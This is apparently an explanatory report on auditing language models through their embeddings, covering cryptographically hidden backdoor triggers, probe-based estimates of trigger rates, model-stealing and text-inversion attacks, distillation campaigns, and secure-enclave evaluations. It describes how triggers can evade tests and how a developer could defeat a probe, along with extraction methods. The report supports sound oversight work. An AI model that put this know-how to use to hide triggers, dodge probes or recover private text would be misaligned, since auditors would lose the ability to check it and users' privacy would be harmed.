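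Another of Srivastava's theorems uses cryptography to make triggers common in use but practically impossible to find in tests. Each input contains two strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x for a secret function f. Someone with the right key can compute a matching π for any x, but an auditor without it would have to guess. The auditor must also be unable to compute f, because otherwise they could pick any π and compute the matching x. Srivastava constructed these models as worst cases and doesn't suggest that ordinary models behave this way.

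### What a probe needs to do better

Srivastava's last theorem appears to offer a way out. Suppose a probe can read from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, γ is 0.8. To estimate the average harm in use to within r, with a probability η of failing, the auditor needs

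m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

With γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, this is 11,250 × 5.48, or about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from tests.

The 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, whereas the 62,000 samples are for estimating the average harm in use to within five percentage points. An auditor who has seen one trigger in a test still doesn't know how often users will meet it, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that probing takes 20 times as much effort.

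The theorem also doesn't show that probes work better than questions, because the advantage comes from deployment data, which Srivastava allows only the auditor with a probe to use. A black-box auditor with the same data could run the model on it and average the harm. About 740 samples (ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²)) would be enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. A probe would be useful mainly if the auditor could get embeddings of real inputs but couldn't judge how harmful the replies were.

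Outside auditors rarely have deployment data, and they rarely know how good their probe is. Suppose a probe flags 18% of real inputs and the auditor believes that it recognises 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. The estimated share of triggers is then

(0.18 − 0.10)/0.8 = 10%

If the probe in fact wrongly flags only 5%, the correct figure is (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85, or 15%, and collecting more samples won't fix the error. To measure the probe's quality, the auditor needs many labelled triggers, so they must already have found what they are looking for. Quality measured on one kind of trigger may not hold for another, as happened with the lie detectors. The auditor couldn't produce even one example of the cryptographic trigger to train on.

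The proof behind the figure of 62,000 samples contains an error, so that number isn't guaranteed to be enough even if the theorem's assumptions hold. The proof combines the average harm of flagged and unflagged inputs without accounting for the size of each group. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, each trigger causes the maximum harm of 1, and other inputs cause none. The true average harm is 0.10, but with γ at 0.8 the formula gives about 0.01 however many samples the auditor collects. The estimate is therefore off by about 0.09, more than the theorem's stated limit of 0.05. The error looks fixable, but fixing it would probably change the number of samples needed.

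### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Embeddings could also save queries by letting an auditor estimate the probability of an output that never appeared in the tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their methods splits each last-layer embedding into a part that points towards the unwanted token and the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs.

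Suppose the model produces the token when the two parts add up to more than 5. Two inputs have parts (3, 1) and (1, 3), so both total 4 and neither produces the token. Swapping their second parts gives two new combinations, (3, 3) and (1, 1). Of the four combinations, only (3, 3) totals more than 5, so the estimated probability is 25%. A thousand embeddings yield a million combinations, enough to estimate much smaller probabilities. But if the two parts are never high together in real text, the estimate is too high.

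Wu and Hilton found that extrapolating from embeddings beat plain sampling but did worse than searching for inputs that produce a given output. But the search methods use gradients, which an auditor with only embedding access doesn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest, the search often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining embeddings avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method works in stages, each time keeping the embeddings that come closest to producing the rare output and generating similar ones. If one in ten embeddings pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method was more accurate than recombining in models with one and four layers and about equal in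 a model with two. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as an auditor worried about disasters might, recombining could score better.

Both methods need the table that turns the last embedding into token scores. An auditor who also sees token probabilities could estimate this table by regression. The methods have worked only for single tokens in tiny models. They also assume the embeddings that produce a rare output are extreme versions of ordinary ones. If a hidden trigger switches on a separate mechanism, ordinary embeddings may contain nothing to extrapolate from.

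## What could a developer lose by releasing embeddings?

Embeddings helped some of the audits described so far a lot and others very little. A developer has to weigh that benefit against the risk that a recipient, or someone who steals the recipient's files, could use the vectors to work out part of the model's design, train an imitation, or recover the text that was embedded.

### The model's width and its last table

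A single embedding reveals the model's width. If the vector has 8,192 numbers, the model is 8,192 numbers wide. An embedding from any layer will show this, because each layer adds to the vector without changing its length. Wider models usually have more weights, so the width is a clue to the total number of weights, which companies often keep secret.

But outsiders have found the width without embeddings. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked it out from token scores, which a model computes by multiplying its final embedding by the output table. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose scores are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the first two always determine the others, so the width must be two. For a real model, this takes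 slightly more queries than the width, and the calculation has to allow for rounding.

The method found the width of five of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 because the model's vectors effectively use only 757 of their 768 dimensions. Finding the width cost $1 for OpenAI's ada model (1,024) and $2 for its babbage model (2,048). OpenAI confirmed both widths, along with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it asked the researchers not to publish. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

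The scores were also enough to recover ada's output table for $4 and babbage's for $12, but only up to a change of coordinates. For example, if every embedding were twice as long and every weight in the table half as large, the scores would be the same.

Releasing embeddings together with scores removes this ambiguity, because an outsider can then use the regression described earlier to find the table. Suppose the fourth token scores 5 when the embedding is (3, 1) and 0 when it is (1, 2). The token's weights a and b must satisfy 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 0, so they are 2 and −1. Carlini and colleagues note that a 2021 study had extracted a private final layer in much the same way. The encoder before that layer was public, so anyone could compute the embeddings.

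The table is a small part of the model. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, it has 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for it, and no obvious way to extract deeper layers, because those layers aren't linear. But they had no embeddings to work with. If a developer released every token's vector from two neighbouring layers, an outsider would have the inputs and outputs of one layer and could try to copy it separately, which should be easier than copying the whole model.

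### Copies trained on vectors

An imitator can copy a model's behavior without recovering any of its weights. In the more common kind of model extraction, they send inputs to the model, collect its answers and train their own model to give the same ones. A vector gives them more information to train on than a label does, because it may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a label chosen from ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits.

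*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) compared a copy of an image encoder that had learned from the encoder's vectors with one that had learned from labels. The original encoder was trained on 50,000 small photographs. A linear classifier trained on the original's embeddings reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the copy that had learned from vectors and 66.9% for the copy that had learned from labels.

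They also copied a larger encoder trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. The last two columns give the accuracy of classifiers trained on each encoder's embeddings.

| Queries | As a share of the original's training images | Clothing, 10 types | Everyday objects, 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 89.0% | 38.9% |
| 250,000 | 21% | 90.2% | 57.0% |
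| Original encoder | | 91.9% | 71.5% |

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that an imitator can sometimes copy a model with less than 15% of the queries used in training. This held for the clothing task, but on the harder task a copy made with 21% still scored more than 14 points below the original.

Two years later, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied text-embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere. They collected vectors for about nine million search queries and web passages, for an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They trained BERT to produce vectors pointing in the same directions. Renting a chip to train each copy cost at most $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total.

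The copies were good but did not match the originals. On a search benchmark covering many subjects, scored from 0 to 100, the larger copy of Cohere's model scored 47.1 against the original's 52.8, and the larger copy of OpenAI's scored 46.7 against 52.5. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was itself a version of BERT. Tamber and colleagues inferred its link to BERT from a published tokenizer, the length limit on inputs and the number of values in each vector. Even a minor design detail like the number of values can therefore help an imitator choose a starting point.

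In both studies, the company sold the vectors themselves, so a copy of h reproduced the whole product. But someone who perfectly imitated the first 24 layers of a 40-layer chat model could only turn text into vectors, and would still have to train a g to generate text from them.

### Imitation of frontier models

The known campaigns against leading chat models collected text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

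Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory of September 2026. They named six Chinese companies that they say took billions of tokens from American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in July 2026, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering and that users normally can't see.

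If these accounts are right, imitators can make substantial progress without embeddings. But text may be getting harder to collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut data harvesting by around 90% to 99%. If text does become harder to collect, embeddings might become more attractive to imitators.

An experiment on a small model gives some idea of how much embeddings would add. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to teach this skill to a fresh copy of the original model, using different kinds of output from the trained one.

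| What the copy learned from | Its accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the likeliest tokens, on the maths questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Scores for all tokens, on the maths questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and token scores | 45.7% | 103% |

The second row applies indirectly to embeddings, which Nie and colleagues didn't test. A last-layer embedding determines the score of every token, so an outsider who has estimated the output table can calculate all the scores from it, even if the developer's service shows only a few. That would move an imitator from the first row to the second. An auditor who already receives the model's replies is in the third row and has little left to gain. Seeing every score may not help an imitator with every skill. In a similar test on programming, scores for the most likely tokens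 alone recovered 46% of the gain, about as much as scores for all tokens, while written answers again recovered all of it.

Developers use embeddings when they shrink their own models. Tamber and colleagues mention DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to match the original's hidden states as well as its predictions. So embeddings would probably help an imitator somewhat. But nobody appears to have shown that an imitator could extract a frontier model from the number of embeddings an audit would produce.

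### Different inputs, different embeddings

Third, releasing embeddings could expose the inputs, although many engineers have assumed that an embedding is too scrambled to turn back into text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard language models, two different inputs almost never have the same embedding, even if the embedding comes only from the last token.

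The proof starts with two different texts and the squared distance D between their embeddings, which depends on the model's weights. Every step in the model is real-analytic, a special kind of smooth function, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. For example, with only two weights, a and b, D might be (a − b)². This is zero only when a = b, and two weights chosen at random have zero probability of being exactly equal.

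D is nonzero for at least some weights, because Nikolaou and colleagues construct a set of weights that separates the two texts. A model with random starting weights therefore gives them different embeddings with probability 1. Training doesn't change this, since a training step can't collapse a region of possible weights into a set with zero volume. Because there are only finitely many texts up to the model's maximum length, the result holds for all pairs of texts at once.

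The theorem applies only if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, the model uses smooth functions throughout, and attention runs only from left to right. A developer could deliberately break the result by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof doesn't cover image encoders or text-embedding models whose attention runs in both directions, such as Google's.

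It also assumes perfect precision, and on a real computer it can't hold for every long text. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, though, so this offers users little protection.

In practice, the embeddings of different texts stay well apart. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token embeddings of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any of six models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They also found no matches when the weights were stored with only 4 or 8 bits each, a case the proof doesn't cover.

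### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly from the embeddings of all its tokens at one layer. The first embedding depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose embedding matches. It then finds the second token the same way, placing each candidate after the known first token, and continues to the end of the text.

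SIPIT keeps the search manageable by working one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token text requires at most 320,000 trials, whereas guessing the whole text at once could take 32,000¹⁰. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose promising candidates. On Mistral-7B, it tried 0.19% of the vocabulary per token on average and recovered all 50 ten-token texts in the test, in just under two minutes each. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 twenty-token texts, some of which were random strings.

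SIPIT needs the model's weights because it checks each guess by computing the embedding that the guess would produce. An attacker without the weights can instead collect many texts with their embeddings and train a second model to predict text from an embedding. Such models usually recover text only approximately.

Embedding access could also substitute for the weights. A slower version of SIPIT tries tokens at random and doesn't use gradients, so in principle someone could check each guess by submitting it to the developer's interface. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, recovering each token would take about 16,000 requests on average, and fewer if a language model suggested likely next words. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't try this, but it means withholding the weights may not be enough to protect the text.

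A follow-up study from July 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski), tested a different search on last-layer embeddings from GPT-2 Small. The search gradually adjusts a made-up token vector until the model's output matches the target, then looks for the nearest real token. With standard settings, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. Allowing twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%.

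SIPIT did better on the same kind of text, recovering 100 out of 100 and taking 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method took 18 to 31 seconds. The new method most often failed on commas and on words like "the" and "of", whose vectors lie close together, but it recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. A 90% success rate could therefore still expose nearly everything private in a message. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only short English texts on one small model, whose weights they had, and didn't try any defences.

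### Whose text is at risk

In an ordinary audit, the auditor writes the prompts, so recovering them from the embeddings reveals nothing new. Privacy is at risk when a developer releases embeddings of users' conversations, perhaps to let an auditor estimate how often a hidden trigger occurs in real use. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the law should treat such embeddings like the text itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that a model's weights aren't personal data, but they point out that the commissioner was discussing training data and didn't consider embeddings of users' messages.

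Embeddings could also expose text that developers keep secret. Many developers put their own instructions before each conversation, and some hide the model's reasoning. If the auditor receives a vector for every token, including the hidden ones, the auditor may be able to recover that text. OpenAI accuses imitators of trying to extract this hidden reasoning. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing vectors only for text the auditor is allowed to read, although vectors for text that follows a hidden passage will still contain traces of it.

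### Gigabytes and information

Embeddings take up far more space than text. An embedding of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes 16,384 bytes, so one million tokens produce about 16 gigabytes of embeddings from a single layer. The text, at roughly four characters per token, takes about 4 megabytes, or one four-thousandth as much.

The 65-billion-weight LLaMA model has this width, and its weights take 130 gigabytes at the same precision. Embeddings of eight million tokens from one layer would take as much space, though that doesn't mean they contain the model.

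The input and the weights fully determine an embedding, so 16 gigabytes of embeddings add no information for someone who already has both. Someone without the weights does learn about the model, but less with each additional vector. About 8,192 varied embeddings (134 megabytes), together with their token scores, are enough to work out the output table. Another terabyte would improve the estimate of that table only by averaging out rounding errors.

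Small releases can also do more harm than large ones. The embeddings of a patient's ten-token message take up 164 kilobytes and may reveal the whole message. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 written solutions, probably about a megabyte of text, transferred nearly all of the model's skill in mathematics.

The size of a release is still a rough guide to whether an imitator would have enough examples. Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on 3,000 transcripts, using 256 numbers from each of six layers per transcript, which comes to 9 megabytes at 16 bits. The OpenAI vectors that Tamber and colleagues trained on would take up more than 50 gigabytes at the same precision. A copy of OpenAI's model trained on 100,000 examples instead of 8.7 million scored 59.4 on a search test, compared with 71.7 for the original. Most audits would produce fewer than 100,000 examples.

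### Defences and their cost to the auditor

Limiting the number of queries is the simplest defence, and it suits audits better than public services because a developer can hold a named auditor to the limit by contract. A public service can't easily enforce a limit against someone with 24,000 fake accounts. A cap of 50,000 queries would allow most of the tests described so far, including the one that needs 21,000 texts to detect a group mentioned in 1% of them, but it would rule out estimates of very rare failures. It also wouldn't protect a small image encoder, since Dziedzic and colleagues made a close copy of one with 9,000 queries.

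Adding random noise to the vectors lowers performance for legitimate users as well as for copies of the model. In one test by Dziedzic and colleagues, noise lowered a copy's performance by up to 10% and legitimate users' by 1% to 2%. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) did not find that noise hurt copies more in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*. A little noise lowered performance by less than 1% for both, and a lot lowered it by between 15% and more than 40% for both.

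How much added noise weakens an audit depends on the finding. Suppose a probe separates two groups by two standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the groups would lower the AUC to 0.84. If the noise is different each time, both an auditor and an imitator can average it out by sending the same input repeatedly.

Adding noise to the embeddings may not protect private text either. SIPIT can still recover the text if the noise moves each embedding by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. More noise might stop it, but none of these studies measured how much it would take or how useful the embeddings would still be.

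Dubiński and colleagues therefore propose noise that grows with the variety of a user's queries. Their system, B4B, divides the space of possible embeddings into 4,096 regions and tracks the share E that a user's embeddings have reached. With their settings, the standard deviation of the noise is approximately

σ = 10^(7.5E − 6)

A user who has reached 30% of the regions gets negligible noise of 0.0002. At 80%, the noise rises to 1, and about 0.5 was enough to reduce the classifiers to guessing. Customers who wanted embeddings for a single task stayed under 30% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. An imitator who sent 100,000 varied photographs got a copy that scored 12% on a ten-category task, compared with 68% without the defence. Even this nearly useless copy scored 70% on the clothing photographs, so the high clothing scores in the 2022 study are weaker evidence of successful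 imitation than they look.

Unfortunately, such a system could treat a thorough audit as an attack. An auditor searching for unexpected failures needs varied inputs, and would get noisier vectors as the search went on. To stop people from splitting their queries between accounts, B4B also gives each account its own transformation of the vectors, such as reordering or stretching the coordinates. This barely affects probes but can change cosine similarities. An auditor who wants to compare embeddings before and after an update would need the developer to use the same transformation both times.

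A developer can hide the model's width by shortening the vectors. For token scores, Carlini and colleagues suggest the opposite, adding meaningless dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is. But shortening is probably a weak defence against imitation. The copies made by Tamber and colleagues searched about as well with 768 numbers per vector as with OpenAI's full 3,072, so a short vector can hold much of the information needed for search. Shortening may not protect private text either, since 256 numbers at 16 bits each have 4,096 bits in total, far more than the 17 needed to identify a token. Auditors can lose little when vectors are shortened, as in Goyal and colleagues' work on lie detectors.

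Releasing one average vector per text is a better defence for private text, because SIPIT needs a separate vector for each token. The theorem suggests that even one vector usually identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved it for the last token's vector, not an average. They also leave efficient recovery of the text from one vector to future work. With only an average, the auditor loses any signal that appears in only a few tokens.

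A watermark can help prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an image encoder so that a small network could tell from its embeddings whether a picture had been rotated by more than 180 degrees or by less. Copies of the encoder inherited this ability, and after only 10,000 queries they were detectably better at the test than an unrelated encoder. The method takes an auditor almost no effort. But the developer has to build in the watermark during training, and it is useful only if the developer can later test the suspected copy.

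These defences are all for vectors that leave the developer's servers. If the auditor's probe runs where the embeddings are stored, for example in a secure enclave, and only the results are released, an imitator has far less to train on.

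## How can embeddings be examined without handing them over?

An auditor who wants to know how well a probe works needs only the probe's scores, or perhaps just its AUC, so the embeddings can stay with the developer or on a machine that neither side can read. These arrangements differ in what each side learns about the other.

| Arrangement | What the auditor gets | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
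| The developer sends vectors | Every embedding | The test inputs, but not the probe |
| The auditor sends a probe | Scores | The test inputs and the probe |
| The auditor works on the developer's premises | A look at the embeddings, usually without copies | Potentially everything the auditor does |
| Both sides use a secure enclave | Only the results both agreed to release | Only the results both agreed to release, and the code it approved |

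An auditor who sends probes to the developer can use the returned scores to work out the embeddings. If an embedding is (3, 2), a probe with weights 1 and 0 returns 3, and a probe with weights 0 and 1 returns 2. For an embedding of 5,000 numbers, the scores from any 5,000 sufficiently different probes are enough to work out the whole vector. The developer can prevent this by limiting the number of probes per input or by releasing only one AUC for the whole test.

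Having the developer run the probe may be riskier for the auditor than for the developer. The developer needs the probe's weights and the test messages to run it, and could then train its next model until that particular probe stops working.

Auditors who work on the developer's premises can explore more freely, but the developer sets the limits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a review for the evaluation group METR in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its agents were involved in a hacking incident. They read transcripts rather than embeddings, and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Auditors who use the developer's computers also can't easily hide their tests or prove which model they examined.

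### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Attestation is the hardware's proof of which software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain how this works in *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes.

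Before sending any data, the auditor checks that the signature is genuine, that the report includes a random number the auditor has just supplied (otherwise someone could reuse an old report), and that the hashes match the expected ones. To find the expected hashes, the auditor builds the software from its public source code or relies on someone else who has. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, which lets the auditor open an encrypted connection to that enclave and no other.

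A flaw in the hardware or software could break these guarantees, even though Trask and colleagues say that breaking them would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors, since a chip will sign the hash of any software, even if it is faulty.

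Before Meta launched a WhatsApp feature that summarises private messages inside enclaves, the security firm Trail of Bits found several such flaws that compromised users' privacy. Meta has since fixed them all. The firm's report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), warns that anything the enclave reads but doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. For example, a settings file left out of the hash could change what the approved software does. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that the technology lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence.

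### A probe audit inside an enclave

Trask and colleagues set out seven steps for testing a model's replies, and the same steps would work for a probe. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret messages, half from children, and wants to know whether a chatbot's embeddings at layer 24 encode the user's age.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the test and on what will come out of it, in this case one AUC rounded to two decimal places.
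2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both request an attestation report and check it.
4. The developer uploads a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but has made-up weights. The auditor uses it to find mistakes in the audit code.
5. The developer uploads the real weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the messages, their labels and the code that trains the probe.
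6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the model on the messages and keeps the embeddings in encrypted memory. It trains the probe on 700 messages, tests it on the other 300 and releases the AUC. The enclave then shuts down, and the embeddings are gone.

The sixth step poses a problem because the developer's code may reveal the model's design and the auditor's code may reveal the method. PySyft, the open-source software that Trask and colleagues use to manage these steps, therefore works with a tool that lets each side hide parts of its code. The tool checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data over a network. The auditor can then approve the developer's code without reading all of it, because the hidden parts cannot send out the test messages.

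An auditor using a linear probe has little code to hide, because the calculation is a standard weighted sum. Only the weights are secret, and the auditor can upload them as data. But a developer who can't see the weights can't tell whether the probe is designed to copy out an embedding one number at a time.

Limiting the output is a better way to stop an auditor from smuggling out embeddings than reviewing the code. An AUC rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, which is less than 7 bits of information. An embedding of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 80,000 bits, so the auditor would need about 12,000 of these AUCs to smuggle out one arbitrary embedding. *Auditor in a box*, which proposes having a language model inside an enclave answer agreed questions about private data, suggests a stricter limit of one bit, a yes or a no.

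### The double-blind test of Gemini

In the first trial between two organisations, in 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, which develops PySyft, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to run GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The public model and data stood in for secret ones. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

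In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the model's weights and the prompts were secret. It supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit, ran this evaluation and graded the replies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second one with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

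According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work on a commercial model, but not how safe that model is.

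The tests also didn't involve the model's internals. The technical report describes only prompts and replies, so this was a black-box evaluation, though the setting was unusually private.

Google's own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google can't see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report is more cautious. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

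Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. The arrangement protects well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat.

### Reading a large model's embeddings in an enclave

The best evidence on internals comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight graphics chips and recorded embeddings as the model worked. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and so has an interest in the result, but their breakdown of the delay is detailed and not especially flattering to the platform.

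Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor to the graphics chips. Normally, the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. Pour Demain's recording tool, vLLM-Lens, copies out the embeddings with small pieces of code that run between these instructions. They don't run during a replay, so the tool has to turn replay off. The enclave encrypts the traffic between the processor and the graphics chips, which adds far more overhead when there are hundreds of instructions per token instead of one.

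The times in the table apparently come from a separate run, since McCann-Sayles and Verma give only percentages for GLM-5.1 itself.

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Replay off, nothing recorded | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Replay off, embeddings recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

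Nearly all of the enclave's overhead comes from turning replay off rather than from recording the embeddings. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping replay on for the layers the auditor isn't reading.

These percentages leave out the effect of turning replay off, which makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. Reading embeddings inside an enclave therefore takes nearly five times as long as normal service. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the announcement of an event about this research, gives 5% to 7% extra time for a model of the same size, but that figure is for ordinary replies.

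Still, even a fivefold slowdown hardly matters for an audit. At 2.2 seconds per message, the enclave would process 3,000 test messages in under two hours. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the Gemini test.

Pour Demain's test shows that the recording works at this scale, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it doesn't show that a developer would trust the arrangement with a secret model. *vLLM-Lens*, the tool's announcement, states that the tool reads only the running vector that each layer updates, not the separate steps within a layer. That vector is enough for most of the probes described so far.

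### A standard interface for reading internals

Developers run their models on different private software, so each new audit could require a new recording tool. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls for a common standard named the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. An auditor inside an enclave could use it to request signals from a model's computation without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information leaves the enclave.

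Pour Demain's design for such a system, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, would let auditors record embeddings, steer the model, calculate gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks processed each token. An auditor could then test whether a concept affects the model's replies. The developer would be able to restrict and monitor the results that leave the system.

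According to the ICML proposal, enclaves are ready for production use, but the interface is only a design that someone still has to build and test. The proposal recommends a small pilot facility and offers three ways to set one up, each of which distributes trust differently between the parties.

Others are less confident about the enclaves. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) called the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluation in enclaves was one to four years away. It also said that nobody knew how well current chips would withstand a determined attacker, and that new chips might be needed. The Gemini and Pour Demain tests have since shown that evaluations can run in enclaves, but they didn't examine whether an attacker could break in.

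Larger models may create new ways for information to leak. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single graphics chip, but the biggest models need many, and according to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details.

### Linking the audited weights to the product

McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that attestation lets auditors know they are "testing the correct weights" is only partly true. In the Gemini test, Google loaded the weights into the enclave as data, and hashes of the software don't identify them. The approved code could hash the weights and release the hash with the results, which would identify the exact file the auditor tested. But if the developer had uploaded a specially prepared, safer version of the model, the hash would identify that version rather than the one the auditor meant to test.

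The most direct remedy is to run the public product in enclaves too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this and describes a prototype that uses Meta's Llama-3.1. Before sending a message, a user's software would check that the service is running a model that passed its audit. This may become practical, since *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on enclaves for commercial services.

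The developer would have to audit every version it serves, because even a quantized copy of the same model has a different hash. The audit would also have to cover the instructions the developer adds before each conversation.

If the product runs outside an enclave, the auditor can compare it with the audited model by sending both the same prompts and applying one of the statistical tests for silent updates. The developer could see any prompts sent to the public service, so the auditor would use ones they don't mind revealing. Karvonen and colleagues' more sensitive check on embeddings needs a trusted copy of the model, which an enclave could hold without giving the auditor the weights. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a related protocol, SVIP, that turns a model's hidden states into evidence of which model produced a given output.

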